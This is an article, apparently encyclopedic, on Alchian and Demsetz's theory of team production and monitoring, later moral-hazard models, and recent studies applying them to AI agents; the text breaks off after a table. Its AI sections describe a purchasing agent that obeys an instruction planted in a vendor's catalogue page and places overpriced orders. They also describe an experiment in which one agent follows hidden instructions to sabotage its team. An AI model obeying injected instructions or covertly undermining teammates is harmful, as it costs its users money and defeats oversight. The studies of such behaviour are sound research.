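# Alchian and Demsetz's theory of team production and monitoring, applied to AI agents

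## The 1972 paper: joint work, hard measurement and the monitor

The theory of team production is an economic explanation of why firms exist and why most of them have someone in charge. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz, economists at the University of California, Los Angeles, set it out in the 1972 article "Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization". They argued that firms arise from a measurement problem. When people make something together, the finished product doesn't show how much each of them contributed, so somebody has to watch them work and needs a reason to watch carefully. In *100 Years of the American Economic Review*, Arrow, Bernheim and colleagues (2011) chose the article as one of the top twenty from the journal's first century. Since 2025 researchers have also applied the theory to AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions.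 People who delegate work to these systems need to know whether it was done properly and, when several systems worked on it together, which of them to credit or blame.

### Two men loading a truck

Alchian and Demsetz give the example of two men who together lift heavy cargo into trucks. Anyone can find the total weight they loaded in a day, but nobody can tell from that total how much each man contributed. The total could be the same whether one man strained at every crate while the other rested a hand on it, or both worked at a moderate pace, so more accurate scales would not help.

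Had each man carried small boxes to his own truck, two weighings would settle the matter. Alchian and Demsetz put the difference in terms of marginal product, which is the change in total output when one input increases a little and the others stay fixed. Write Z for output and X₁ and X₂ for the amounts of two inputs. Team production is production in which

∂²Z / ∂X₁∂X₂ ≠ 0.

This cross-partial derivative measures how the marginal product of one input changes as the amount of the other changes. If it is not zero, the output one man adds by lifting harder depends on how hard the other is lifting, and total output is not the sum of a separate output for each man. In a separable case such as Z = X₁² + 2X₂², the derivative is zero. The first input yields X₁² and the second yields 2X₂², regardless of the amount of the other, so a buyer could pay for each separately.

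Much ordinary work combines joint effort with parts that can be judged separately. The Fraser Institute's *Firms Exist to Solve Problems* (2023) describes colleagues who write a report together. They first spend several days brainstorming about topics, style and length, and nobody can say afterwards how much of the result came from whom. Each then writes a chapter, which a reader can judge on its own.

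Team production needs several kinds of resource and an output that does not break up into separate parts. Alchian and Demsetz add a third condition, without which there is no problem of organisation: the resources must belong to different owners. A carpenter who works alone with her own lathe also combines two inputs whose contributions she could never separate, but this makes no difference to her because she bears the whole loss if either performs badly. Once the labour and the lathe belong to different people, or two people supply the labour, somebody has to divide the proceeds. Alchian and Demsetz call this task metering, which means measuring each input's productivity and apportioning rewards to match.

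### What holding back costs

A small example (not from the 1972 paper) puts numbers on the problem. Two workers supply efforts a and b, and together they produce

Y = a + b + 0.5ab.

The last term makes this team production because it makes the cross-partial derivative 0.5 rather than zero. A worker who makes an effort of e bears a disutility of e²/2, in the same units as output.

A small increase in the first worker's effort adds 1 + 0.5b to output per unit of effort and costs him a per unit. The two workers' joint surplus is largest when these are equal, so a = 1 + 0.5b, and by the same reasoning b = 1 + 0.5a. Solving the two equations gives an effort of 2 from each worker. Output is then 6, each worker's effort costs 2, and the surplus is 2.

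If the workers split the output equally and no one checks their effort, each bears the full cost of his own effort but receives only half of what it adds. He therefore stops where a = ½(1 + 0.5b). When both do this, each chooses 2/3, output drops to 1.56 and the surplus drops to 1.11.

A promise to work hard would not hold. Suppose both men have agreed on an effort of 2, which leaves each with a net gain of 1. If one of them cuts his effort to 1, output falls to 4. His half is 2 and his effort costs him 0.5, so his net gain rises to 1.5. His partner, who kept his word, also gets 2, but his effort costs him 2, so his net gain is zero.

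| Arrangement | Efforts | Output | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each works alone | 1 and 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Team, equal split, no monitor | 2/3 and 2/3 | 1.56 | 0.44 | 1.11 |
| Team, one breaks the agreement | 1 and 2 | 4.00 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| Team, best efforts enforced | 2 and 2 | 6.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |

The two men would earn a surplus of 1 working separately and could earn 2 working together. Without supervision, they get about a ninth of that increase.

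An outsider who knew the production formula exactly and saw an output of 6 could not tell whether both men had worked equally hard, because efforts of 4 and 2/3 also produce 6. Even if he knew their efforts, he could not divide the output by working out how much would be lost without each man. If either had stayed at home, the other's effort of 2 would have produced only 2, a loss of 4. The two losses add up to 8, more than the pair made. The excess comes from the joint term, which contributes 2 of the 6 units and belongs to neither man. *Marginal Productivity Analysis in Teams* criticises Alchian and Demsetz for treating the problem as a practical one of high measuring costs, when separating the contributions of inputs with a synergy between them is impossible in principle. The practical difficulty is enough for their argument, though, because a supervisor does not have to divide the 6 units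 between the men, only to tell whether each is lifting.

### From the shirker to the owner

In this theory, a team member shirks when he supplies less effort than he would if he bore the full loss from holding back. He need not be unusually lazy, since people value ease as well as income. If detecting shirking cost nothing, his pay would fall by everything the team lost, and he would choose his effort accordingly. Because detection is costly, his colleagues bear part of the loss. His incentive to work depends on his private share, the fraction of the team's gain from his effort that goes to him. That share is one half in the example and one tenth in a team of ten with equal shares. Economists now call this kind of problem moral hazard, in which an action is burdensome to the person who takes it and others cannot fully observe it.

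Alchian and Demsetz gave two reasons why market competition is not enough to keep team members from shirking without a boss. Outsiders could offer to replace a shirker for a smaller share of the proceeds, but they would need to know which teams have a shirker and who it is, which total output does not reveal. An outsider who joined the team would also be at least as tempted to shirk as the man he replaced, since he too would bear only part of the loss.

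Suppose that in the example a newcomer takes one man's place for 40 percent of the output instead of half. The newcomer's effort settles at about 0.55, below the 0.67 of the man he replaced. The remaining worker, who now gets 60 percent, works somewhat harder and ends up with 0.63 instead of 0.56, so he prefers the swap. But output falls from 1.56 to 1.53.

Alchian and Demsetz propose a specialist monitor. If the total output does not show who contributed what, someone can look at the inputs instead, such as who lifts, who leans and who takes a long time over the straps. The monitor observes the team members, estimates their contributions, directs them, sets their rewards and can replace them. It helps to make this one person's job, because if everyone watched, watching would itself be a shared effort, and each member would get only a small share of the benefit. In the example, a monitor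 who can enforce an effort of 2 from each member raises the surplus from 1.11 to 2, so he is worth hiring if he costs less than 0.89.

But a monitor can shirk too, and on a fixed wage he has every reason to. Who monitors the monitor? Competition from rival monitors helps a little, with the weaknesses it had before. Alchian and Demsetz's answer is to make him the residual claimant, the party who keeps what is left of the output after all others have received their pay. Suppose he promises each worker 2.56 for an effort of 2, which leaves the worker exactly as well off as under the equal split. The wage bill is 5.11 and the monitor keeps 0.89, out of which he has to cover his own trouble. If he now fails to notice that one man is working at 1, output is 4, the wages are still 5.11, and he is 1.11 out of pocket. The whole loss from his inattention falls on him, so nobody needs to stand behind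 him. (Bengt Holmström corrected the reasoning at this point in 1982, though he kept the outside claimant.)

The Fraser Institute account gives an example of teams without a residual claimant. A professor gave every member of a student group the same grade, and most groups appointed a leader whose duties included watching for shirkers. The leader earned nothing extra for this and could not remove anyone, so he had little incentive to confront a classmate. Discipline came largely from reputation, because the students took classes together for two years, told one another who had shirked, and left known shirkers out of later groups. Shirking fell but did not disappear. This is an anecdote, but it suggests that reputation can partly substitute for a residual claimant where the same people keep working together.

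Workers could also hire the monitor, rather than the monitor hiring them. *Cheung on Alchian and Demsetz* (2015) repeats a story that the economist Steven Cheung used to tell. On a fast stretch of the Yangtze, teams of men hauled boats upstream while an overseer whipped them on. An American passenger demanded that someone stop the brutality. The captain told her that nothing could be done, because the men owned the right to pull boats there and had hired the overseer themselves. The story supports the theory's claim that workers want supervision when each fears the others will slack. But it counts against the claim that the monitor hires the workers and keeps the residual, since this overseer works for the team and nothing in the story gives him the residual.

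Alchian and Demsetz define the owner of what they call the classical firm by five rights:

- to be the residual claimant;
- to observe what the inputs do;
- to be the one party common to all the contracts with inputs;
- to alter the membership of the team;
- to sell these rights.

The owner's claim to the residual gives him a reason to monitor, and his right to observe the workers gives him the information he needs. Because he is the common party to every contract, he can change one worker's terms without renegotiating everyone else's. His control over membership lets him add or remove workers based on what he has seen. The right to sell gives him a longer-term incentive, since an owner who builds a team of reliable people can collect the value of their future output when he sells the business, as the Fraser Institute text points out.

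A firm of this kind emerges only if two conditions hold. First, team production must yield more than separate work followed by exchange, even though each member's marginal product is expensive to measure directly. Second, it must be economical to estimate that marginal product by watching or specifying what the inputs do. In the example, the first condition provides the 0.89 that a monitor could recover, and the second determines whether monitoring costs less than that.

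Hart (1989), in *An Economist's Perspective on the Theory of the Firm*, objected that the two conditions need not lead to a firm, because a team could buy its monitoring on the market, as independent businesses do when they pay an outside auditor. The 1972 argument explains why someone has to monitor the team and why that person needs a stake in the result, but it is less clear why that person has to be an employer.

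### Lawyers and shareholders

Alchian and Demsetz explicitly acknowledged that a large class of work fails the condition of being easy to observe. A foreman can direct dock workers in detail without loading the truck himself, because their movements are obviously connected to the cargo. A lawyer at a desk may be constructing an argument or planning a holiday, and watching him reveals little about which he is doing. A supervisor who wanted to direct his preparation of a case in detail would have to do much of it himself.

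When teamwork is worthwhile but monitoring is not, Alchian and Demsetz predicted profit-sharing, in which members get a stake in the result and more freedom. The drawback, shown in the second row of the table, is that each partner's private share shrinks as partners join, from a half with two to a twentieth with twenty. They therefore expected such arrangements in small teams. The Fraser Institute account adds that partners in a law firm have the expertise to recognise a colleague's poor work, which outside shareholders lack. This is a slightly different argument, that monitoring in law firms is possible but only another lawyer can do it. Monitoring by colleagues might explain why some law firms have hundreds of partners, which the private share alone cannot.

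In *The Firm Is Dead; Long Live the Firm*, Alchian and Woodward (1988) gave a more general term for the difference between the dock and the law office. They call a resource "plastic" if its user can choose among a wide range of legitimate decisions. A drug laboratory is plastic because its managers can pursue either a modest, safe project or a long shot and defend the choice. A steel mill's managers have far fewer options. Plasticity does no harm if the resource is cheap to monitor. Their example is cash, which can be turned into almost anything but leaves records. Problems arise when a resource is both plastic and costly to monitor, which they expect in law, architecture, engineering and software, among other businesses.

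The large company presents the opposite difficulty, because its residual belongs to thousands of shareholders, none of whom gains much by supervising the managers. According to the Fraser Institute's account, Demsetz returned to this in 1983 and argued that the aim was to balance the cost of shirking against the cost of supervision, rather than to eliminate shirking. Owners who tolerate shirking have higher production costs, while owners who supervise closely spend money on supervision. Competition should push companies towards the arrangement with the lowest combined cost, which for some means a few large shareholders and for others many small ones. This is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to test, since nearly any pattern of ownership could be the cheapest for some company. The 1972 paper reported no measurements, and its evidence was the fit between the argument and familiar forms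 of organisation.

### Firing the grocer

In the paper's best-known passage, Alchian and Demsetz argue that an employer has no more power to give orders than a customer has. They call the common belief to the contrary a delusion. An employer who dislikes an employee's work "can fire or sue, just as I can fire my grocer" by shopping elsewhere. Telling a typist to type this letter rather than file that document is, in their view, like telling the grocer which tuna to hand over. In both cases, the two parties continually renegotiate terms that both must accept, and either can leave. They distinguish the firm by its team use of inputs and by one party's central position in all the contracts.

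Alchian and Demsetz were arguing against Ronald Coase's standard account of the firm. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why firms exist if prices direct production. Within a firm, a workman moves from department Y to department X because someone orders him to, not because relative wages have changed. Coase's answer was that using the market has costs. People have to discover the relevant prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange, and over a long period a buyer cannot say in advance exactly what he will want. It is cheaper to sign one contract under which the employee, for a certain payment, agrees to obey directions within certain limits. The firm grows until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as leaving that transaction to the market or to another firm.

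Alchian and Demsetz accepted that firms have an advantage when markets are costly to use, but they thought the claim too general to refute and wanted to say which costs matter. Coase had in mind mainly the costs of finding and agreeing on terms, while Alchian and Demsetz meant the costs of telling who contributed what. The two theories differ in the case of an office of clerks whose individual output anyone could count. Coase's theory could explain why the clerks are employees, if the employer cannot foresee the tasks, but team production does not explain it.

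Alchian and Demsetz also disagree with Coase about the residual. For the economist Frank Knight, one mark of a firm was that one person guarantees the others' incomes and keeps what is left. Coase dismissed this as irrelevant, because an entrepreneur may sell his services for a fixed sum and pay his workers a share of the profits. In the 1972 theory, the residual gives the monitor a reason not to shirk.

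Later economists have mostly sided with Coase on authority. Klein (2006), in *Coase and Simon Got It Right, Alchian and Demsetz Got It Wrong*, holds that authority in firms is real and that organisations differ inherently from markets, even if they share some features. Herbert Simon, the Simon of the title, modelled employment in 1951 as the acceptance of an employer's authority. Hart grants that the grocer argument revealed a weakness in Coase's account, which never explained what makes an employee obey. But he also notes that an employee legally owes duties of loyalty and obedience that an independent contractor does not.

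Hart and Moore (1990) gave a fuller reply in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*. An unhappy customer can only drop the whole shop, while its owner can dismiss one assistant and keep the premises, the stock and the rest of the staff. In Hart and Moore's example, a chef on a yacht could, at a cost of 100 to himself, learn a cuisine worth 240 to one rich customer and nothing to anyone else. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later have to bargain with both the skipper and the customer. An equal three-way split would give him 80, so he does not learn the cuisine. If the customer owns the yacht, the skipper is replaceable, so the chef splits the 240 with the customer alone. He gets 120, so he learns it. He serves the customer's interests because the customer controls the galley he needs for his work, whereas a shopper has no such control over a grocer's assistant. Hart and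 Moore credit Alchian and Demsetz with observing that a boss can shut workers out of the firm's assets, but Alchian and Demsetz did not see in 1972 how much power this gives the boss.

Alchian changed his position in the 1988 article with Woodward. They argue that a team's value comes partly from durable knowledge that the members have acquired about one another, and that members fear holdup as well as shirking. Once someone has made an investment that is worth little outside the team, the others can threaten to leave unless he gives up part of the return. The members with the most to lose from holdup will pay the most for control, so they become the owners, whether they supply capital or labour. Alchian and Woodward also separate ownership from direction, which the classical firm had combined. Whoever is best at deciding what the members should do should direct the team, and that person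 need not own any part of it.

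## 1982 to 2025: models and tests of pay and monitoring in teams

In the 1972 theory, the residual claimant's job is to monitor the workers. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), by the economist Bengt Holmström, gives the claimant a different job that requires no monitoring. Holmström proved that members who divide exactly what they produce cannot, in general, all have the right incentive to work. An outsider can restore that incentive by absorbing the difference between what the team produces and what its members receive.

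### Why no division of the output works

In the two-worker example, the best effort for each man is 2, and together they produce 6. If one man cuts his effort to 1.5, output falls to 5 and he saves 0.875 in effort. To deter him, a pay scheme would have to cut his pay by at least 0.875 when output drops to 5. Nobody can tell from an output of 5 which man held back, so the scheme would have to cut both men's pay by at least that much, or 1.75 in all. But if they share whatever they produce, their joint pay falls by only 1. However they divide it, at least one of them would lose 0.5 or less by slacking, which is less than the 0.875 he would save.

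Holmstrom and Tirole (1987), in *The Theory of the Firm*, give the general argument. The two men are paid s₁(Y) and s₂(Y), where Y is output. A worker chooses the efficient effort only if each extra unit of output brings him a full unit of pay, so s₁′ and s₂′ must both equal 1. But if pay adds up to output, s₁′ + s₂′ = 1, so they cannot both equal 1. This version assumes that pay changes smoothly with output, which rules out bonuses for reaching a target. The step from 6 to 5 above also works for pay rules with jumps. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, fills in the gaps in Holmström's proof.

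Holmström's solution was to let total pay differ from output. Suppose an outsider takes the output Y and pays each worker Y − 3. Each worker now receives everything he adds, so he raises his effort until a = 1 + 0.5b, and both choose 2. Each is paid 3, which leaves him 1 better off after the cost of his effort. The outsider doesn't have to watch them work. He is needed because when output falls by 1, the workers' combined pay falls by 2, and someone else has to receive the difference.

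Economists call this breaking the budget, and it offers a reason to keep owners out of the work. Holmstrom and Tirole suggest that this separation of ownership from work distinguishes corporations better than monitoring does, since partnerships and cooperatives also have supervisors. They also point out that the people who monitor in firms are rarely the residual claimants.

### An outsider who gains from failure

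The outsider in the example keeps Y − 2(Y − 3), or 6 − Y, so he gains when output falls. If one man drops his effort to 1, output is 4 and the outsider makes 2. The man loses only 0.5, so a secret payment of 1 from the outsider would leave both better off. The man's partner, who kept working, would end up with a net loss of 1.

Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, argued that firms pay for supervision, even though budget-breaking would save that money, because the outsider gains when output falls, which creates a moral hazard. The monitor in Alchian and Demsetz (1972), however, pays fixed wages and so loses when output falls.

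| What the outsider does | His net at output 6 | At output 5 | At output 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches, and pays wages of 5.11 in total | 0.89 | −0.11 | −1.11 |
| Pays each worker Y − 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Pays each worker 3 if output reaches 6, otherwise nothing | 0 | 5 | 4 |

The all-or-nothing contract in the last row also supports efforts of 2 and 2, but it gives the outsider the most to gain from a near miss. Also, a worker who expects his partner to do nothing will do nothing himself, because earning his 3 would take an effort of 6, at a cost of 18.

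In *The presence of moral hazard in budget breaking*, Gaynor (1989) replied by working out when the outsider can cheat and designing a payment scheme that gives him no reason to. In the example, a fixed fee would make him indifferent to output. But the money the workers forfeit would then have to go to someone else who cannot interfere with the work, or to nobody.

Teams whose members dislike risk may not need an outsider. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, proposed a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member after a bad result. The remaining member collects the penalties, so pay still adds up to output. The threat works because members fear the gamble more than a sure loss of the same average size.

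Holmström came to distrust strong financial incentives inside firms. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), he called them potentially very dysfunctional and gave the example of Wells Fargo, where managers sold phony accounts to raise their bonuses. His "informativeness principle", which the lecture also covers, explains when monitoring is worthwhile: an extra signal improves a contract only if it provides information about the agent's action that the existing measure does not. If rain can also reduce the load to 5, a foreman's report that both men were lifting meets this test.

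### Five workers and an observer

Grosse, Putterman and Rockenbach (2011), in *Monitoring in Teams*, tested whether teams would choose to hire a central monitor. According to their 2008 draft of the article, they put students at the University of Erfurt into anonymous groups of five team members and one "observer", and did not let them talk to one another. In each of 30 rounds, every member received 10 tokens and chose how many to put into a joint project, which tripled them. Under equal division, a member got back only 0.6 for each token contributed, and so earned more by keeping it.

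Monitoring changed how the revenue was divided. Each member could buy one unit of monitoring for one token. If the group bought enough units (two in some groups, four in others), half the revenue was divided in proportion to members' contributions, and each contributed token returned 1.8 tokens to its contributor. With five units, all the revenue was divided this way, and each contributed token returned 3. Alternatively, the observer could buy the monitoring and keep a quarter of the revenue. Each group played five rounds without monitoring, five with monitoring by members and five with monitoring by the observer. It then voted on who should monitor before each of the last three blocks of five rounds.

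With full contributions, members earned 29 or 30 per round if they monitored themselves and 22.5 under the observer. If monitoring failed and nobody contributed, they earned about 10. Self-monitoring could fail because each member would rather leave others to buy the monitoring. Even so, in the 24 groups where monitoring cost members and observers the same, the observer won only one of 72 votes. Groups that monitored themselves bought enough monitoring to make full contributions worthwhile 93 percent of the time. Many members seem to have bought a unit every round, at the risk of wasting one token, rather than rely on others to buy it.

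The observer became popular when Grosse and colleagues tripled the cost of monitoring for members only. He won 11 of 18 votes, although groups whose members kept doing the monitoring earned more than those that hired him. In a further version of the experiment, no selfish member could gain by paying for monitoring, whatever the others did. Of eight groups, one chose the observer at the first vote, four at the second and five at the third, as members' monitoring declined.

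These teams needed monitoring, but most did not need a central monitor with a claim on the output. The clearest support for Alchian and Demsetz comes from the version of the experiment that was hardest to construct, since small changes to its parameters removed the conditions it depended on. The experiment also favored self-monitoring, because spending enough tokens on it always produced an accurate division, whereas no amount of watching a lawyer would do so. The project was not team production in the strict sense, because its revenue was three times the sum of the contributions and the measurement problem came from the rules of the game rather than from the work.

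### Alchian's later view

If workers can watch one another this well, the need for a monitor does not explain why outsiders own so many firms. In 1988 Alchian explained it by holdup, arguing that ownership goes to the members who have most to lose from holdup. Alchian and Woodward add that the team can rent whatever is not specialised to it, including the labour of employees who could earn as much elsewhere. They also observe that people often resist free-riding even when the gain is large, and admit that they do not know enough about why. The students' behaviour in Erfurt fits that observation.

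In *Specificity, Specialization, and Coalitions* (1984), Alchian still relied on measurement when he tentatively defined the firm by two features together: inputs whose performance is hard to measure and resources exposed to holdup. A comment on the paper objected that a craftsman who has a single worker complete each order can measure what that worker produces, yet he surely heads a firm.

### AI agents that respond to rewards

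Two models from 2025 extend the economics of teams to AI agents and make opposite assumptions about those agents. *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) assumes that agents adjust their behaviour to maximise rewards, that their effort uses costly resources, and that the system's designer cannot observe their individual actions. The designer chooses both the number of agents and their rewards. Ray proves that the best team size depends on the environment, including how uncertain it is, while the best reward does not.

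A simplified calculation (not Ray's own) shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent receives a fraction s of what it produces and bears an effort cost of e²/2, so it chooses e = s. Its measured performance becomes noisier as the team grows, and the designer has to compensate it for the risk. With n agents and a noise level R, the team is worth

n(s − s²/2 − Rn²s²/2).

When R is 0.01, the best choice is ten agents with s = 0.5. If R rises to 0.04, a designer who must keep all ten should cut s to 0.2, which makes the team worth 1. A designer who can also change the team's size does better by cutting it to five agents and keeping s at 0.5, which makes the team worth 1.25. Halving the team returns each agent's risk to its old level, so the old reward is still the best one. If noise did not grow with the team, the designer would have to change the reward instead.

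Ray then adds a supervising agent, which gets a better signal of the workers' performance the more it spends on monitoring. This agent is also self-interested, so the designer has to reward it for monitoring, which raises the 1972 question of who monitors the monitor. Team size is still the variable that adjusts, and the designer does best to match the most able supervisors with the most able workers. Ray offers no experiment, and the model includes risk aversion, which is easy to interpret for a dock worker but much harder to interpret for software.

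### AI agents that never shirk

Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics*, assume instead that an AI agent always exerts effort. Their workers act in sequence. Each sees whether the previous one worked, but not whether it was a person or an AI agent. The employer sees only whether the whole project succeeds, and pays bonuses if it does. Following an earlier model by Eyal Winter, they show that the employer can pay lower wages because workers see whether the previous one worked. Each person shirks if the worker before him did, and this "domino effect" makes someone who shirks early less likely to get his bonus.

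In an illustrative example, three workers each have an effort cost of 33, and the chance of success is 5, 25, 50 or 80 percent when none, one, two or all three work. If the third shirks, the chance falls from 80 to 50 percent, so he needs a bonus of 33/0.3 = 110. If the second shirks, the third does too and the chance falls to 25 percent, so the second needs only 33/0.55 = 60. If the first shirks, both others do too and the chance falls to 5 percent, so the first needs only 33/0.75 = 44.

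An AI agent in the middle position works whether or not the first worker did. The third worker sees only the agent's effort, so he can't tell whether the first worker shirked. The first worker's shirking now lowers the chance of success by 30 percentage points instead of 75, so his bonus rises from 44 to 110. The table includes the AI agent's effort as a cost of 33 to the employer.

| Use of the AI agent | First worker's bonus | Second's | Third's | Expected cost |
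|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 60 | 110 | 171.2 |
| Always second | 110 | – | 110 | 209.0 |
| Always third | 60 | 110 | – | 169.0 |
| First 40%, third 60% of the time | 60 | 82.5 | 110 | 163.0 |
| First 20%, third 60%, idle 20% | 55 | 82.5 | 110 | 162.8 |

The pattern matches what Cheng and colleagues prove for three-worker teams. The employer randomises which worker to replace, never choosing the middle one and choosing the last one most often. The first two workers' bonuses rise, and the last worker's stays the same.

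Leaving the AI agent idle can save the employer money because it makes the first worker less certain that someone at the end will work regardless, so he accepts 55 instead of 60. The saving here is only 0.2, far less than the gain from randomising. Cheng and colleagues also find that an employer would prefer an AI agent that can shirk. This makes sense if the agent's shirking can pass the signal to later workers. Experiments on AI agents in 2025 and 2026 bear on whether real systems ever shirk.

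### Who should watch whom

In both models, someone else can check the workers' tasks. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (Ichihashi, Li and Zou, 2026) considers work that only people with related expertise can judge, such as software engineering. An agent who works learns the right answer to her own task, and answers to closely related tasks tend to agree. The employer can therefore pay her when her report matches that of an agent with a closely related task.

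When two engineers check only each other, both may guess, because if each expects the other to guess, working does not make their reports any more likely to agree. Ichihashi and colleagues look for the cheapest contract under which working is the only outcome consistent with rational agents who reason about one another. In that contract, the employer checks the agent whose task is closest to his own expertise. That agent then has a reason to work whatever the others do, so her report is credible, and the employer uses it to check the next agent, and so on down the chain. Reports never affect the pay of anyone higher up the chain.

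Suppose that correct answers to adjacent tasks agree 90 percent of the time, a guess agrees half the time, and effort costs an agent the equivalent of 1 unit of pay. An agent whose neighbour checks her needs a bonus of 1/(0.9 − 0.5) = 2.5 when their answers agree, which costs the employer 2.25 on average. If the employer checked her directly from two steps away, agreement would fall to 82 percent and the average cost would rise to 2.56.

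The chain makes no use of what junior agents know about their seniors' work. Mutual checking can be cheaper if agents coordinate on it, as the Erfurt groups did without a hierarchy. The chain also affects what the organisation studies. Agents cost less to motivate when their tasks are close to each other and to the employer's own field, so he assigns too much familiar work and too little new work. Ichihashi and colleagues find that he can reduce this distortion by assigning tasks randomly and confidentially. Agents can then spread out over unfamiliar problems, and none can rule out that a colleague is working close enough to check her work.

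## 2025 and 2026: whether AI agents shirk and what monitoring them costs

Workers in the 1972 theory shirk because they value ease as well as income. As Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents*, AI agents do not dislike work. Developers could in principle design the agents' reward functions so that they never shirk, and nobody would then need to monitor them or enforce contracts against them. Information and incentive costs help keep firms from growing indefinitely, so Hadfield and Koh expect profound changes in industry structure if AI agents avoid those costs.

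They are less sure that developers can count on this. An AI agent optimises something, but training leaves its goals opaque, and a reward function, like a contract, cannot cover every case. They cite a language model that researchers had trained to write insecure code, which then also advised a user with marital troubles to hire an assassin. Agents might also cheat in ways that people cannot detect, in which case other AI agents may be better monitors.

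In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) accept that an artificial agent has no interests of its own, but argue that its decisions can still differ from those its user would have made. They imagine an agent that reorders supplies for a manufacturer. A vendor's catalogue page contains an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent complies and places forty orders at 20 percent above the market price before the monthly review.

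They attribute such losses to gaps in specification, information and observation. Nobody can specify an objective completely, so an agent told to resolve tickets quickly may close them unresolved. The agent also acts on material that its user never sees, such as the catalogue page. The user sees the forty orders but not the steps that led to them. Incentive pay doesn't work on an agent with no interests, so the remaining remedies are monitoring and built-in limits on what the agent can do.

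The two positions are compatible. The purchasing agent carried out its task diligently but relied on bad information, which is not shirking. An agent that never shirks may therefore still need monitoring, though for a reason Alchian and Demsetz did not have in mind.

### When one operator owns the whole team

Alchian and Demsetz's third condition for an organisational problem was that the inputs belong to different owners. A team of AI agents run by a single operator does not meet this condition. The operator collects the whole output and bears the whole loss, as a carpenter does when she works with her own lathe, so the proceeds do not have to be divided.

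An operator who owns all the agents doesn't have to divide rewards among them, but still has to measure what each one contributed. If nine agents produce faulty software, the operator may not notice the fault, and cannot tell from the software alone which agent to correct or replace. A carpenter can monitor a lathe more easily because it does only a few things. An agent that can choose among many defensible ways to do a job is closer to what Alchian and Woodward called a plastic resource.

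The ownership condition holds again when agents from different companies work together. Darapaneni and colleagues note that losses may then fall on parties who never agreed to the delegation.

### Paying to warn a teammate

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tests whether AI agents respond to a private share as the economics of teams predicts. It cites Alchian and Demsetz (1972) and builds on Holmström's theorem. In the game, each agent chooses among several options, one of which is unsafe. Only a teammate can find out which one, by incurring a query cost and giving up a local reward of 0.35. The teammate can then post a warning.

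To isolate the incentive, Malenfant scripted the partner's behaviour so that a query always led to team success and keeping the local reward always led to failure. Team success was worth 1 in total, and he varied the share of it that went to the agent under test. That agent also received 0.15 for its own correct choice in either case. With a private share of s and a query cost of k, its payoffs were:

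- if it queried, 0.15 + s − k;
- if it kept the local reward, 0.15 + 0.35.

Querying and keeping the local reward give the agent equal payoffs when s = 0.35 + k. At a query cost of 0.10, an agent that cares only about its own payoff should start querying once its share exceeds 0.45. With a share of 0.40, it gets 0.45 by querying and 0.50 by keeping the local reward, so it leaves its teammate exposed. With a share of 0.50, it gets 0.55 by querying, so it helps. The team gains from the query in both cases, because success adds 1 and the query uses up 0.45.

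Malenfant had each model make 3,015 decisions at nine query costs. The table shows how often each model queried, first with the scripted partner and then in the full game, where both agents were free to choose.

| Model | Share 0.05 below the switching point | At the switching point | 0.05 above | Full game, cost 0.30 | Full game, cost 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% | 70% | 4% |
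| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% | 46% | 13% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 3% | almost 100% | 20% | 24% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | over 50% | over 50% | over 50% | 8% | 3% |
| Fable 5 | over 50% | over 50% | over 50% | – | 0% |

Sol, Opus and Nemotron switched, on average, within 0.03 of the predicted share. Muse queried less often when its share was low but still queried at least half the time. Fable queried in 97.9 percent of decisions where querying left it worse off. Every model identified the action with the higher payoff at least 99.7 percent of the time, so Fable had not misunderstood the payoffs. Some of Fable's and Opus's explanations mention the private loss and put the teammate's safety first.

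Opus's results are the hardest to interpret. It queried in only 15 percent of decisions just below the switching point, but in 46 percent of all decisions in which querying did not benefit it. It must have helped more often when it lost more by helping, which neither selfishness nor a simple concern for the teammate would predict.

In the full game, both agents had to query, pass on what they learned and act on the warnings. If its partner queries, an agent earns more by keeping the local reward once the cost of a query, k, exceeds 0.15. But each agent gets 0.65 − k if both query and 0.35 if neither does, so the pair gains from querying up to a cost of 0.30. Sol queried 99 percent of the time at 0.15 and 70 percent at 0.30, so it was still cooperating at a cost where free-riding would have earned it more. Fable reversed its behaviour with the scripted partner, querying only 6 percent of the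 time at 0.15, and its teams did not succeed at any cost. A model's response to a private share in the simple test did not reliably predict its behaviour in a team.

Teams also failed for reasons unrelated to incentives. At a query cost of 0.10, the small model Gemma-2-2B queried in 78 percent of cases but passed on the information in only 9 percent. Mistral NeMo 12B produced output in the required format 7 percent of the time. Neither model's teams ever succeeded, and someone who saw only that they failed could not have told incompetence from shirking.

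Malenfant assigned the payoffs in the prompt, so the experiment measures how closely a model follows a selfish objective that someone has given it. This limits what it can show about shirking, because a dock worker already dislikes lifting when he comes to the job, whereas these models lost only points in a text when they queried. Real agents may acquire selfish objectives, for instance if a developer rewards each of them for finishing its own part with few resources. But the problem is easier to fix than in a human team, because points do not have to come out of the team's output. An operator can tell every agent that it receives the full value of the team's success.

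### When everyone looks for a culprit

Heo, Kim and Suh (2026), in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, measured what teams lose by having every member monitor the others. In each of 720 episodes, four agents running on GPT-5.4 mini made soup together for three minutes in a version of the video game Overcooked. In three quarters of the episodes, one agent had hidden instructions that made it misbehave about 30 percent of the time. Half of the teams received a prompt to point out bottlenecks and ask the relevant teammate about them. The other half also had to identify who was causing the trouble.

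| Hidden behaviour of one member | Soups, bottleneck prompt | Soups, culprit prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Says one thing and does another | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Takes over teammates' jobs | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Leaves ingredients in inconvenient places | 2.7 | 4.8 |

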